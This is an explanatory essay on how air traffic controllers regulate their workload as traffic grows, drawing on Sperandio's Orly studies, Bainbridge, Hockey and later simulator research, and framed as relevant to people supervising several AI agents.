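# How air traffic controllers change their working methods as traffic rises, and what this predicts for people supervising AI agents

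## What air traffic controllers do and how their workload is measured

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in good order, from the taxiway at one airport to the taxiway at another. They work from towers and radar rooms, mostly by talking, and tell pilots where to go and how high and fast to fly. Psychologists took an early interest in the job as a way to study mental work. Researchers were already trying to measure controllers' workload in the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in American air traffic control.

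Traffic in a controller's airspace can double within an hour, and the same person has to handle it. Controllers cope partly by changing how they work, and researchers have been documenting those changes for half a century. The subject now also matters for people who supervise several AI agents at once, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with only occasional human input. Nobody has decades of records on how these supervisors behave as the number of agents rises.

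### One flight, from clearance to landing

Before an airliner leaves Boston for Chicago, the airline files a flight plan, and controllers along the way receive a flight strip for it. The strip is a slip of paper, or an entry on a screen in newer systems, that shows the call sign, aircraft type, route and height. Controllers mark their instructions on the strip as they give them. They need this memory aid because, some minutes after telling an aircraft to climb, they must remember to check that it stopped climbing where it should.

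The pilot then needs a clearance, which is a controller's authorisation to proceed in a stated way, such as flying a certain route, climbing to a certain height, or taking off. When the clearance comes by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller checks this readback for errors. A wrong readback takes one sentence to correct. But nobody expects it, as the National Research Council points out, so the controller has to listen carefully to every readback to catch the occasional error.

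Tower controllers manage the taxiways, the runways and the air close to the airport, partly by looking out of the window. Soon after take-off, they pass the aircraft to approach control, which also handles departures and works by radar. An airport's radar reaches up to 60 miles, according to the *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. En route control handles the cruise from large centres that may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft. Each change of controller is a handoff. As the FAA defines it, one controller transfers the aircraft's radar identification to the next, and the pilot changes radio frequency.

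Managers divide a centre's airspace into sectors, which are blocks with fixed sides, floor and ceiling. One controller or a small team is responsible for each sector. By the FAA's definition, sector boundaries are based on the main traffic flows, altitude layers and controllers' workload, so they reflect an estimate of how much one person can handle.

Splitting a busy sector among more controllers helps only up to a point, because each new boundary means more handoffs and more coordination between neighbours. *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995), a literature review for the FAA, cites the psychologist David Hopkin's argument that splitting becomes counterproductive once the extra coordination outweighs the work it saves. Aircraft also spend less time in a small sector, which leaves the controller less time to build up a picture of the traffic.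 Adding staff can therefore reduce workload only so far, and beyond that a good deal depends on how each controller works.

A controller's first duty in any sector is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance or height apart. The minimums vary with the airspace and the equipment. En route, under radar, aircraft must usually be either five nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and closer to an airport the sideways minimum is often three nautical miles. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are predicted to lose separation unless someone acts. American en route controllers have software that shows a red alert when it predicts that two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other, and a yellow one for anything between five and about twelve. Controllers also find conflicts by eye, which is hard because the radar screen is a flat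 map with heights printed on it as numbers, so they have to imagine the third dimension.

To resolve a conflict, the controller changes the height, speed or direction of one or both aircraft. Giving an aircraft headings to fly instead of its planned route is called vectoring. Vectoring is flexible but takes attention, because the controller will need to give the aircraft at least one more instruction to return it to its route.

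Near Chicago, aircraft converge from several directions on a few runways, and approach controllers have to merge them into lines with suitable gaps. They do this largely by vectoring and speed control, making one aircraft's path a little longer and another's a little shorter. If more aircraft arrive than the runways can take, controllers send some to a holding stack, where they fly circuits around a fixed point, one above another, and usually leave from the bottom. Holding burns fuel and delays passengers, but it also gives the controller some relief. Peter Jorna, whose 1991 work the National Research Council cites, used it as an example of how controllers have more say over the pace of their work than people suppose. Once our airliner leaves the stack, it gets its approach clearance, is handed off to the tower, and lands.

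### Task demand and workload

The same number of aircraft can give a controller different amounts of work. Suppose a sector holds ten airliners. On one day they fly in the same direction on parallel routes, all farther apart than the minimum separation. None of the 45 possible pairs will lose separation as long as every aircraft stays on course, so the controller greets each crew, watches, and hands them on. On another day, five fly east and five fly north, all at the same height and over the same crossing point. Any eastbound flight may meet any northbound one, so the controller has 25 pairs to check, and whether each pair will conflict depends on speed, wind and timing.

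Task demand is the work that the traffic makes necessary, whoever is working, and it is much greater at the crossing. Workload is the effort that the controller actually puts in or feels. Two controllers can have different workloads with the same crossing traffic. One handles each pair of aircraft as it comes, turning one aircraft a few degrees and slowing another, and tries to disrupt each flight as little as possible. The other moves all five northbound flights to a lower level well before the crossing. That takes five short instructions and leaves no crossing problem to solve, but the five crews fly lower than they wanted and burn more fuel. Both controllers faced the same task demand, but their working methods (the ways they chose to handle the traffic) differed, and so did their workloads.

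Mogford and colleagues also separate task demand from workload. In their model, the sector and its traffic together produce what they call complexity, and the controller's strategies, the quality of the equipment, and personal differences such as age and experience determine how much workload results. Other writers do not always make this distinction. The National Research Council found "workload" used to mean the demands of the task, people's effort, their performance, their physiological state, and how hard they feel they are working. A 1976 study by Schmidt tied it to how often events require a decision and an action from the controller team, which is a measure of task demand. A report that workload rose with traffic may therefore mean little more than that task demand rose, so readers have to check what each author measured.

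The distinction also matters when traffic is light. Experiments reviewed by the National Research Council showed that people doing simple watching tasks can report workloads as high as those of problem solving, although psychologists had long assumed that watching for rare events was undemanding as well as dull. An almost empty sector may therefore be tiring to look after.

### The usual measures

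The simplest measure is the aircraft count, usually the number under control at a given moment or the peak over some period. It measures task demand only roughly, as the ten airliners show. The FAA refined it for designing sectors. According to Mogford and colleagues, its planners took the peak hour of a day busier than about nine in ten days, counted arrivals, departures, other flights, emergencies, special flights and coordination, multiplied each count by a weight and added up the results. The formula left out some factors the FAA itself listed as relevant, such as gaps in radar and radio coverage and military activity, perhaps because they are hard to put a standard number on.

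More elaborate formulas have not always measured workload better than simple traffic counts. Hurst and Rose (1978) observed controllers on 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York, and found that ratings of how busy they looked correlated with the peak traffic count but not with the more sophisticated load factors. A similar study of 65 sectors in 1993 did find a link between complexity and activity. The National Research Council doubted that visible activity was a good measure of workload in either study, since a controller may sit still and say nothing while thinking hard about a difficult crossing.

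Radio time, the share of the period that the controller spends talking and listening, has the same weakness, but researchers can measure it from recordings without disturbing anybody. Mogford and colleagues report that when Davis and colleagues (1963) simulated approach sectors, controllers spent more time communicating at each increase in traffic from half to full load. Radio time may also mark a threshold, since Jorna reported that controllers who spend more than half their time communicating with pilots say their awareness of the traffic suffers. However, it leaves out clearances sent as text messages, which have become routine enough that the FAA added "uplink" and "downlink" to its glossary in January 2026.

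Other measures rely on controllers rating their own workload. With the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), which came out of FAA research in the 1980s, a signal prompts the controller every few minutes at most to press a key on a numbered scale, originally 1 to 10. Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a British method, is similar but uses five buttons, from under-used to overloaded. Both methods record peaks in workload as they happen, but they also add a small task to the job. Late or missing answers are useful too, because they probably mean the controller is busy.

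Controllers complete the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after they finish working. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the researcher combines the six ratings into a score out of 100. Despite its name, the index measures workload in the sense used here. It gives a fuller account than a single key press, but it relies on memory and blends a frantic ten minutes into the calm hour around them.

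Physiological measures of workload include heart rate and its variability, pupil size, blinking and the brain's electrical activity. Researchers can record these continuously, without relying on controllers' ratings of their own workload. But light also affects pupil size, and speech and worry affect heart rate, so researchers generally interpret these measures alongside others.

### When the rating stays flat

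A controller's workload rating can stay the same as traffic rises because the controller spends less time on each aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller rates workload at 4 on a ten-point scale with eight aircraft in the sector, and at 4 again with twelve. Giving each of the eight aircraft 90 seconds of attention in a quarter of an hour takes 12 minutes, and so does giving each of the twelve 60 seconds. The effort is the same, so the rating is honest, but each flight now gets a third less attention. Controllers appear to regulate their own workload by changing their methods, so this can be expected in practice.

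The rating is 4 whether the missing 30 seconds came from no longer offering pilots shortcuts or from no longer checking that aircraft level off at the right height. Dropping the shortcuts uses some extra fuel and a few more minutes, but dropping the checks reduces the safety margin, even if every aircraft levels off correctly that day.

Controllers' spare capacity can shrink without anyone noticing. The National Research Council describes controllers who maintain their performance under a growing load by adjusting how they work, and infers that they have less capacity left for an emergency. The council found little direct evidence in the error records of the time that errors increase in heavy traffic, as this would predict, but it warned against taking the lack of evidence as proof that there is no danger.

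A workload rating is therefore of limited use without a record of what the controller was doing at the time: how many instructions and how much time they gave each flight, which checks they made, and which pilot requests they refused.

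## The theory that controllers regulate their own workload

The simplest model of the job cannot easily explain a workload rating that stays flat while traffic rises. In that model, more traffic makes the controller work harder, and at some point performance suffers. Influence runs in one direction only, so anyone who knew the traffic and the controller's skill could forecast the workload, and workload would never fall while traffic was rising.

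A second model adds a feedback loop, in which workload depends on the traffic and the working method, and controllers choose their method partly based on their current workload. When they feel pressed, they switch to a method that takes less effort per aircraft, so their workload drops even though the number of aircraft hasn't. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature on a cold night, so the boiler's output is a better guide to the weather than the room temperature is.

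### Sperandio's loop

Jean-Claude Sperandio, a French ergonomist, set out the second model in 1971, after watching approach controllers at Orly airport switch from giving aircraft individual routes to using a standard one as traffic grew. He held that a controller's method depends on the person (training, motivation, age, health), on the demands of the task, and on workload, which results from the method. Ergonomists often tried to measure workload, but he thought they paid too little attention to how it changes the way people work.

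Sperandio restated the theory seven years later in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978), which starts from the hypothesis that some procedures take a given controller less effort than others for the same task. As demand rises, controllers increasingly use the easier procedures and relax some of the quality standards they had set for themselves. This lets them avoid a sudden overload and delay the point at which they can take no more traffic.

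Sperandio also distinguished the principal objective, safety, from secondary ones such as speed, economy and convenience. The theory predicts that controllers under load will maintain safety and relax the secondary objectives. The feedback loop alone does not imply this, because controllers could reduce their workload just as well by cutting back on safety checks.

The theory also depends on methods differing in how much mental work they take. Bainbridge (1974), in *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load*, reviewed the early evidence, including a study by Leplat and Bisseret (1965) of controllers looking for conflicts among aircraft described on flight strips. Some controllers grouped the strips by area and others by height. Leplat and Bisseret worked out the minimum number of comparisons and decisions each method needed, and grouping by height needed fewer, since height shows at once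 whether two aircraft could conflict. It was also faster in an experiment, and there were signs that controllers who used it foresaw conflicts earlier. All the controllers were experienced and controlled adequately, so competent controllers can use a more laborious method for years. Bainbridge found something similar among operators who shared out electricity between steel furnaces. They had three ways of working out how far they were off target, some much more laborious than others, and the choice made no observable difference to how well they met the main target.

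Sperandio drew the theory as a graph, which Bainbridge reproduced. As traffic rises, the controller switches to a method that takes less effort, then to one that takes less still. Each switch lowers workload, which keeps it within bounds as traffic keeps growing. Bainbridge warned that the graph is too simple, because in practice controllers mix their methods and the drops in workload are less distinct.

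Bainbridge also pointed out that controllers have to meet the demands of the task while matching their mental work to the capacity they have at that moment. A change of method affects both, so a controller who saves effort by putting all the aircraft on one route may find that the gaps between landings have grown too wide, and has to adjust again. People also adjust in quiet periods, when they tend to use methods that take more effort, so controllers with few aircraft may fill their time with extra service. She admitted that researchers knew "next to nothing" about the criteria people use for these choices, which may not be conscious.

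### A time budget

Workload can fall while traffic rises, as some invented figures show. Suppose a controller's usual method takes 90 seconds of work per aircraft. Thirty aircraft an hour would fill 75% of the hour, and forty would fill all of it. So as traffic rises, the controller switches to a method that takes 60 seconds per aircraft, perhaps by sending every arrival along the same route. Forty aircraft, a third more than before, now fill only 67% of the hour, and the most the controller can handle rises from forty aircraft an hour to sixty.

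| Aircraft per hour (invented example) | Share of the hour at 90 seconds each | Share of the hour at 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 67% |
| 45 | 113% (impossible) | 75% |
| 50 | 125% (impossible) | 83% |
| 60 | 150% (impossible) | 100% |

A controller who is busy for 75% of the hour may be handling thirty aircraft at 90 seconds each or forty-five at 60 seconds each. Busy time is only a stand-in for workload, since a minute spent on a difficult crossing is more demanding than a minute of greetings. The controller has a reason not to use the faster method all day, because the extra 30 seconds per aircraft allows for benefits such as a shorter route for each flight.

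### Looking ahead

Controllers have to change their method before the hour is full. In 2007 Shayne Loft, Penelope Sanderson, Andrew Neal and Martijn Mooij reviewed the research on workload in en route control and proposed a version of the feedback model that accounts for this. *Developing a first-approach model of Air Traffic Controllers' Mental Workload* (Muñoz-de-Escalona, Leva and Lopez de Frutos, 2023) contrasts it with earlier models, in which traffic and airspace impose demands, and experience, skill and strategy only adjust the resulting workload. Those earlier models leave out how controllers manage their own effort and learn from the results of their actions.

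Loft and colleagues proposed that controllers regulate their workload in two ways. They can think about the traffic in a way that takes less mental effort, or they can act on it now to reduce later demands. For example, a controller who moves a flight to another level ten minutes before a busy crossing removes a future problem, so the task demand at the crossing depends partly on the controller's earlier actions.

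Controllers choose a working method using two kinds of information. One is feedback on their current work, such as noticing that time pressure is lowering its quality. The other is feedforward about expected traffic. For example, when they see that many aircraft are about to enter the sector, they rearrange the ones they already have. In both cases they put safety ahead of orderly and speedy traffic, and accept less efficient routes that will need less watching.

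Controllers can also save effort when checking for conflicts. They prefer to use height before speed and heading, and Loft and colleagues suggested that they could spare attention by projecting two aircraft's paths across the map only when vertical separation is in doubt. This takes fewer mental calculations and may miss no conflicts. But it relies on the heights being right, so a misheard clearance could do more harm.

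A simulator study by three of the same researchers supports the emphasis on looking ahead. In *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload* (Sanderson, Mooij and Neal, 2007), 21 professional controllers worked three half-hour segments in an Australian simulator and rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes. Afterwards they watched the video and explained their ratings, pointing strongly to the traffic they expected rather than the traffic they were already talking to. These explanations may be tidier than their thinking was at the time, though the video will have helped them remember.

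### When no cheaper method is left

In the invented example, the controller has no third method to switch to, so busy time keeps rising with traffic. It rises by 17 percentage points from forty aircraft to fifty and by another 17 from fifty to sixty. The rise is steady and smaller per aircraft than under the old method, but waiting time rises steeply.

Aircraft arrive unevenly and some need much more attention than others, so jobs pile up even when the total work would fit within the hour. In the standard textbook queue, arrivals are random and job lengths vary widely around an average, here 60 seconds. A job then waits an average of 2 minutes at forty aircraft an hour, 5 minutes at fifty, 11 at fifty-five and 29 at fifty-eight. At sixty the queue grows without limit. Real controllers take urgent jobs first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the others, but the average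 wait still rises ever more steeply as spare time runs out.

Waiting also creates work. Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues describe how a controller who detects a conflict late has less time to plan and may have to give urgent instructions that disturb other traffic and cause new problems. In the example, if late handling raises the time each aircraft takes from 60 seconds to 72, fifty aircraft an hour fill the entire hour instead of 83% of it. More workload now leads to a slower way of working, which reverses the loop that kept workload steady.

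Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, described the change in behaviour in a 1993 model based on the ratio of time available to time needed. With plenty of time, people work strategically or tactically and plan ahead. As time runs short, they become opportunistic and then scrambled, reacting to whatever comes next. Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues apply the model to controllers, who can no longer keep their picture of the traffic up to date in the reactive states.

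When Bainbridge wrote, researchers knew little about how performance breaks down. The usual assumption was that people first take their normal ways of saving effort too far, hurrying until they make too many mistakes or shortening messages until nobody can understand them. Bartlett's 1943 study of fatigue suggested instead that people first lose the organisation of their work, doing each operation adequately but in the wrong order or at the wrong time. If overload has the same effect as fatigue, which it may not, a supervisor listening to individual instructions might hear nothing wrong.

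In the laboratory, Szalma and Teo (2012) also found that coping can end abruptly. As they raised the demands of a task, workload and stress increased and accuracy declined, falling sharply at the highest levels of demand. Workload did not level off as demands rose, though it should have if people were regulating it. This is only weak evidence against Sperandio's theory if the task offered no easier method, and laboratory tasks often don't.

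### Effort and lowered goals

People can also try harder, and the British psychologist Robert Hockey built his 1997 compensatory control model around this fact. According to *Compensatory Control Model*, an entry on the student site 1Cademy, automatic control is enough to maintain performance in well-learned work with little stress. When an "effort monitor" detects demands beyond what automatic control can handle, a higher, supervisory level of control takes over and mobilises extra effort to maintain performance. Effort is limited, so a response that works for a short peak may fail under long and intense stress. In Hockey's account, people can instead lower their goals by accepting slower or less accurate work or by neglecting less important tasks.

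Hockey's theory partly overlaps with Sperandio's, since lowered goals look much like relaxed standards. *Mesure objective de l'engagement cognitif du contrôleur aérien pour piloter l'automatisation adaptative* (2019), a doctoral project proposal from ONERA-ISAE-ENAC, treats the two theories as complementary because a person under high load can mobilise more resources, as Hockey proposed, or change strategy, as Sperandio observed among controllers.

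Sperandio's and Hockey's accounts differ on how much effort it takes to keep performance steady. On Sperandio's, a controller who has switched to a less demanding method may be under less strain with forty aircraft than with thirty. On Hockey's, a controller who still meets every goal with forty aircraft does so by working harder, and this should have effects elsewhere, such as tiredness after the shift or neglected side tasks. Workload ratings and heart rate should therefore stay level after a change of method and rise if the controller is only trying harder. Quite possibly both happen in the same hour. A controller might handle a five-minute peak by trying harder, since reorganising the traffic also takes time, and a busy afternoon by changing method.

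Methods that take less effort can also have drawbacks that a workload rating would miss. In *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload* (Arnegard, 1991), people doing a resource management task developed a strategy over time that let them handle high workload more efficiently, but that strategy was also associated with errors of complacency.

### What would refute the theory

The feedback model is hard to test because it can explain opposite results. If workload stays level as traffic rises, the controller has regulated it, and if workload climbs, the controller has run out of methods. Sperandio proposed that researchers use changes in method as an indirect sign of load, and Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues plan a monitoring tool partly on that basis. Using method this way may be useful in a control room, but it can't test the theory, because it assumes that load drives method.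 A test needs separate measures of method and workload, taken from the same controller at the same time.

With those measures, several results would count against the theory. For example, a controller might do the same operations for each aircraft in heavy traffic as in light traffic, only faster, until errors set in. Or workload might rise in proportion to traffic even after a change of method, which would mean that the new method didn't reduce the work per aircraft. Researchers would have to look for these results in individual controllers, because controllers change method at different traffic levels. An average over twenty of them could rise smoothly even if each one's workload went up and down in steps.

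A stricter test of the feedback loop would keep traffic constant and raise workload in another way, such as by adding an unrelated task or removing an assistant. If workload drives the choice of method, the controller should switch to a less demanding one. If the controller doesn't switch, the changes seen when traffic rises may be only a habit tied to the number of aircraft, such as using standard routes above seven. That would still be adaptation, but without feedback from workload.

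Working faster is a serious alternative explanation, because it can have the same effect on the time budget as a change of method. A controller who does the same things in two-thirds of the time also gets from 90 seconds to 60. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which people under time pressure worked faster but less accurately (Pew, 1969) or left out low-priority operations (Conrad, 1954). Records of what controllers do can help distinguish the two explanations. Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues predict that under load controllers will talk faster and use shorter messages, which would fit simple hurrying. They also predict that controllers will use more changes of height relative to changes of heading and speed, and will give clearances priority over information. Talking faster would not produce either of those shifts. These predictions were untested when published. The two explanations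 can also overlap, since someone who leaves out a check has both sped up and changed method.

The other rival explanation is that heavy traffic leaves no room for shortcuts. A controller with four aircraft near an airport can give each the shortest path to the runway, but when there are many more, they get in each other's way, and one orderly line may be the only arrangement that fits. The controller would then switch to the standard route regardless of workload. Researchers could test this by replaying the recorded traffic and counting the shortcuts that were still safe when the controller stopped offering them. If plenty remained, lack of room cannot be the explanation.

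Comparing controllers who face the same traffic also helps show whether traffic alone makes them change methods. In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues compared the strategies of two controllers who managed identical airspace in a simulation with a higher workload than usual, but two people are too few to establish a pattern. Bainbridge reports Sperandio's finding that experienced controllers change to economical methods earlier than inexperienced ones, which is stronger evidence that traffic is not the only cause. It does not settle the matter, because experience may also teach controllers to notice sooner that they are running out of room.

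Controllers' ability to look ahead complicates all of these tests. If they change method before a rush arrives, the high workload may never come, and on a graph they would appear to have switched for no reason. An experimenter would have to vary expected traffic as well as actual traffic, for example by announcing a wave of arrivals that never comes.

### Why aircraft counts predict workload poorly

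If the theory holds, workload is roughly the number of aircraft multiplied by the effort spent on each, and more aircraft push the controller to spend less effort on each. In the invented example, going from thirty aircraft to forty lowers workload by 8 points if the controller changes method and raises it by 25 if not. To predict which will happen, a planner would need to know which methods the controller has, how much effort each takes, when the controller tends to switch, and what traffic the controller expects. The formula that the FAA used for designing sectors gave each type of flight a fixed weight, which in effect assumes that the controller never changes method.

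Counts are still somewhat informative, particularly over many controllers and many hours. In the Australian simulator study by Sanderson and colleagues, an existing measure of task load predicted 38% of the variance in workload ratings, and even the best fit of its factors to the ratings explained only 40%. The controllers' choices of method may not account for all of the remaining 60%, because people use a ten-point scale differently and ratings are noisy. The scenarios also covered only moderately high to high workload, and a formula tends to explain less of the variance when the range is narrow.

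Counting controllers' activities seems to predict their workload better than counting aircraft. In *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007) fitted several models to experts' workload ratings for two simulated scenarios. The models that included the number of activities, weighted by priority, accounted for the most variance. But activities depend partly on the controller's method, so predicting them from flight plans requires assuming how the controller will work.

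Some researchers now try to measure workload directly from the controller. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 18 controllers in simulator runs with light, moderate and heavy task load. A model trained on such data can distinguish workload from task demand only if the controllers supply the workload labels themselves. If the labels record how much traffic the experimenters put on the screen, the model will learn to recognise task demand instead.

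## Sperandio's field studies of approach controllers at Orly

Sperandio developed his theory over about a decade of studying controllers. The National Research Council lists a 1967 study by Leplat and Sperandio among the early work on workload in air traffic control. In 1969 Sperandio reported that messages can become less redundant, and in 1971 he published his best-known study, a comparison of routes at Orly, an airport south of Paris. In 1972 he completed a doctoral thesis on workload and working methods. His 1978 paper drew on several studies.

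Approach control suited Sperandio's question because it is much easier to observe than most mental work. Anyone who can see the radar picture and hear the radio can tell whether the controller is giving each aircraft its own path or sending them all along the same one.

Later writers disagree about whom he studied. Mogford and colleagues describe the 1971 subjects as en route controllers. Bainbridge, writing three years after the study, calls them approach controllers, and she is almost certainly right. The controllers she describes were finding each aircraft a short route to the runway, which en route controllers don't do. A report that Sperandio wrote in the same year for a French computing research institute also has approach control in its title. Mogford and colleagues may have made the mistake because he placed the study in an air traffic control centre, and in American usage a "center"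 handles en route traffic. Their review is also mostly about en route work.

Neither Bainbridge nor Mogford and colleagues say how many controllers Sperandio studied, how long he observed them or how he counted traffic. He called the 1971 work an experimental study, which could mean that he set the traffic levels or only that he recorded the work systematically. Mogford and colleagues describe his 1978 paper as a review of field studies.

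### From direct routes to the stack

The clearest result is about routing, and it is the only one for which the summaries give traffic levels. Bainbridge reports that with four aircraft, the controllers used direct routing, finding each aircraft its shortest way to the runway. With eight, they used standard routing, sending aircraft to a stacking point from which a standard approach led to the runway.

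To route aircraft directly, the controller has to know each one's position, speed and ability to slow down and descend, and then judge where it will be when it joins the others near the runway. If one aircraft turns late, the controller may have to change the plan for the next two. A stack removes most of these decisions, because height keeps the waiting aircraft apart and each one leaves along the same path. The controller mainly decides which aircraft goes next and when. Bainbridge reports that standard routing required less knowledge about individual aircraft.

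Four aircraft on four separate paths form 6 pairs that might come into conflict, and eight aircraft on eight paths form 28. If the eight follow one another along a single path, the controller mainly has to watch the 7 gaps between successive aircraft. Counting only the gaps understates the work, since the aircraft still have to reach the stack safely and a fast one may catch up with others farther ahead. Even so, the small difference between 6 pairs and 7 gaps may explain why a controller might find eight aircraft in a line no harder than four on separate paths.

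The figures of four and eight do not show where the controllers switched. One may have switched at five aircraft and another at seven, and a controller may have sent some arrivals direct and others to the stack. Bainbridge also does not explain whether "eight aircraft to handle" means eight on the radio at once or eight due within some period. The numbers come from one airport, with its own runways and the equipment of around 1970, so they are not a general limit on how many aircraft a controller can handle individually.

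The stack makes some flights longer, but the runway causes part of that delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight aircraft reach the area at about the same time and the runway can take one landing every two minutes. The last aircraft will land at best 14 minutes after the first. If it flew a direct route, it would reach the runway too early and have to wait somewhere. If the stack method produces gaps of two and a half minutes instead, the last aircraft lands after 17.5 minutes, and only the extra three and a half minutes are due to the method. With four aircraft there is less queueing, so a direct route is more likely to save time. The service controllers gave up at eight aircraft may therefore have been worth less than the same service at four.

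### Fewer variables for each aircraft

Sperandio also found that controllers considered less information as traffic grew. Mogford and colleagues report that in light traffic, controllers took account of aircraft performance, geographical data and flight levels (the heights at which aircraft fly). As traffic increased, they looked only at flight levels, the most critical data. Mogford and colleagues do not give the number of aircraft at which this happened. The three kinds of data cover more than three variables, since performance alone includes speed, rate of climb and rate of descent.

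Still, the saving could be large. A controller who remembers three items for each of four aircraft has 12 items to remember. With eight aircraft, the same habit would mean 24 items. Remembering only height would reduce that to 8, which by this rough count is less than the controller had to remember with four aircraft.

This finding can be read in two ways, with different implications for safety. It could mean that the change of route made the other information unnecessary. When aircraft are waiting in a stack, height separates them, and the controller doesn't need to work out which could reach the runway soonest. Mogford and colleagues would then be describing the same change as Bainbridge, but in terms of the controller's attention. In that case, the controller has given up the chance to shorten individual flights but has lost no protection against a collision.

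Controllers may instead have stopped considering information that was still useful. Suppose a controller clears one aircraft to climb above another and checks only the two assigned heights. If the climbing aircraft is heavy and gains height slowly, the two may still come close on the way, which the controller could have foreseen by considering its performance. Ignoring that information saves effort but adds a little risk. Both changes would look the same in a count of variables, and neither summary is detailed enough to tell them apart. I would guess the first explanation accounts for most of the change among approach controllers, because the stack fits it so well, but a busy controller could easily do some of both.

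Observers can see an aircraft's route on radar and hear radio messages, but they can't see whether a controller is ignoring its rate of climb. Researchers have to infer that from the questions controllers ask pilots, what controllers remember afterwards, or their own explanations. Neither summary specifies which of these Sperandio used, so the evidence on variables is weaker than the evidence on routes.

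### Messages and the division of work

Bainbridge reports that standard routing involved more talking than direct routing, although the talk was more routine. She also reports that messages became simpler and less redundant as the number of aircraft grew. Sperandio's controllers left out information that pilots did not strictly need and relied more on a compact working language. Both findings can be true, since a controller can send more messages while making each one shorter. Bainbridge gives no figures for the length or number of messages, and it is unclear whether controllers talked more per aircraft or only in total. Total talk would rise with the number of aircraft even if controllers handled each one in the same way.

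If the extra talking was per aircraft, radio time is a poor guide to workload, because it rose when controllers moved to the method that took less thought. Mogford and colleagues describe a study by Krol (1971) that suggests why talking more might be easier. Controllers tended to report less workload when they were controlling an aircraft on the radar screen than when they were only monitoring one. Krol explained that a controller who has just given an instruction can predict the aircraft's position for many seconds, whereas one who is only watching has to wonder what the pilot will do. By the same reasoning, an approach controller who gives every aircraft the same familiar instructions talks more but is less uncertain about what each pilot will do.

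Shorter messages may be less safe if they leave out redundancy, meaning information the listener could have worked out from the rest of the message. Redundancy helps when someone mishears a word. For example, a pilot who hears both the name of a holding point and the direction to it has two chances to notice a mistake. Leaving out the direction may therefore reduce safety slightly, while leaving out a greeting does not. Bainbridge's summary does not distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

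The controllers also divided their work differently as traffic increased. Sperandio treated the division of tasks between controllers at the same station as one of the processes to study, alongside reasoning and the exchange of information. Bainbridge confirms that this division changed with the number of aircraft, but not which tasks moved or at what point. A controller's workload rating can stay level as traffic rises if a colleague has taken over the telephone calls to neighbouring sectors. The team may then be working harder, with less help in reserve if traffic grows again.

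### Principal and secondary objectives

Sperandio's theory predicted that controllers would maintain safety and relax secondary objectives as traffic rose. Mogford and colleagues write that he found this repeatedly, so the evidence goes beyond the comparison of four and eight aircraft. However, these findings come from one researcher's programme, and Mogford and colleagues don't report how much speed or economy controllers gave up.

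The distinction works because safety leaves controllers a lot of freedom. Bainbridge points out that they can use many different methods, however inelegant, as long as they meet the overall safety criterion. She adds that whether two methods are equally acceptable depends on how strictly the task specifies the details of performance. If an airport required every arrival to land within five minutes of its shortest possible time, a controller with eight aircraft might no longer be able to use the stack. This rule would turn a secondary objective into a requirement and take away one of the controller's ways of limiting workload.

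Because controllers set the relaxed standards for themselves, outsiders may not notice the change. Pilots aren't promised the shortest possible route, so a pilot who gets a longer one has no reason to complain, and a supervisor has no broken rule to record. Some secondary objectives are more visible, though. Mogford and colleagues list the quick movement of aircraft and efficient operation among the official goals of the American system, and pilots notice when they are circling in a holding stack.

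The changes at Orly therefore differ in how easily other people could have seen them:

| Change as traffic grew | What controllers may have given up | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard routes through the stack | Shorter flights and lower fuel use | Pilots, airlines and anyone watching the radar |
| Simpler, less redundant messages | Extra information, and perhaps some protection against mishearing | Anyone listening to the radio |
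| Fewer variables considered | The chance to tailor each flight, and perhaps some warning of trouble | Probably only the controller |
| Different sharing of tasks | Spare capacity in the team | Colleagues at the same position |

The controller may not notice the change either. Bainbridge cites Bartlett's finding that tired operators did not notice that their methods had changed and their performance had worsened, though this may not apply to a controller who is busy but alert. It is still a reason to record what controllers do as well as ask them about it afterwards.

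### How much the observations can prove

Sperandio's studies show that professional controllers switch to a different method as traffic grows, sending aircraft to a stack instead of finding each one a direct route. This is a stronger result than a drop in the time spent on each aircraft, which could come from using the same method faster.

Another field study from the same period supports the same conclusion. Soede, Coeterier and Stassen (1971), whose work Bainbridge summarises, timed the stages of approach controllers' work and recorded variables such as the number of communications and changes in traffic. They found that the correlations between the durations of the stages varied with the level of activity. Controllers were probably reorganising the work, because speeding up every stage by the same proportion would have left the correlations unchanged, although they could also have hurried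 some stages more than others. Coeterier's experiment of the same year also found that strategies changed with the number of aircraft.

The reason the controllers changed methods is harder to establish. Traffic, workload and the shortage of space near the runway all rise together in a busy hour, so observation alone cannot show that workload caused the switch. If managers put their most experienced controllers on the busiest shifts, experience could also explain part of the difference between quiet and busy periods, because Sperandio found that experienced controllers switch earlier. Watching the same controller at both traffic levels would remove this problem, but neither summary makes clear whether he did. Some variation may not be a response to load, since people with time to spare sometimes try a new method for variety.

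The evidence on safety is even weaker. Bainbridge reports that direct and standard routing were "equally safe" but does not explain how Sperandio judged this. He may have found that both methods kept aircraft at the required separation, as one would expect of professional controllers on an ordinary day. He cannot have compared accident rates, because accidents are far too rare for a study of this kind.

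Even losses of separation would probably be too rare to show which method is safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers lose separation once in every 10,000 flights using direct routes and twice using the stack. An observer who watched 1,000 flights under each method would have about a 90% chance of seeing no losses with direct routes and an 82% chance with the stack, so the most likely result is no losses under either method. By a common statistical rule of thumb, seeing no losses in 1,000 flights shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit 30 times the rate assumed for direct routes.

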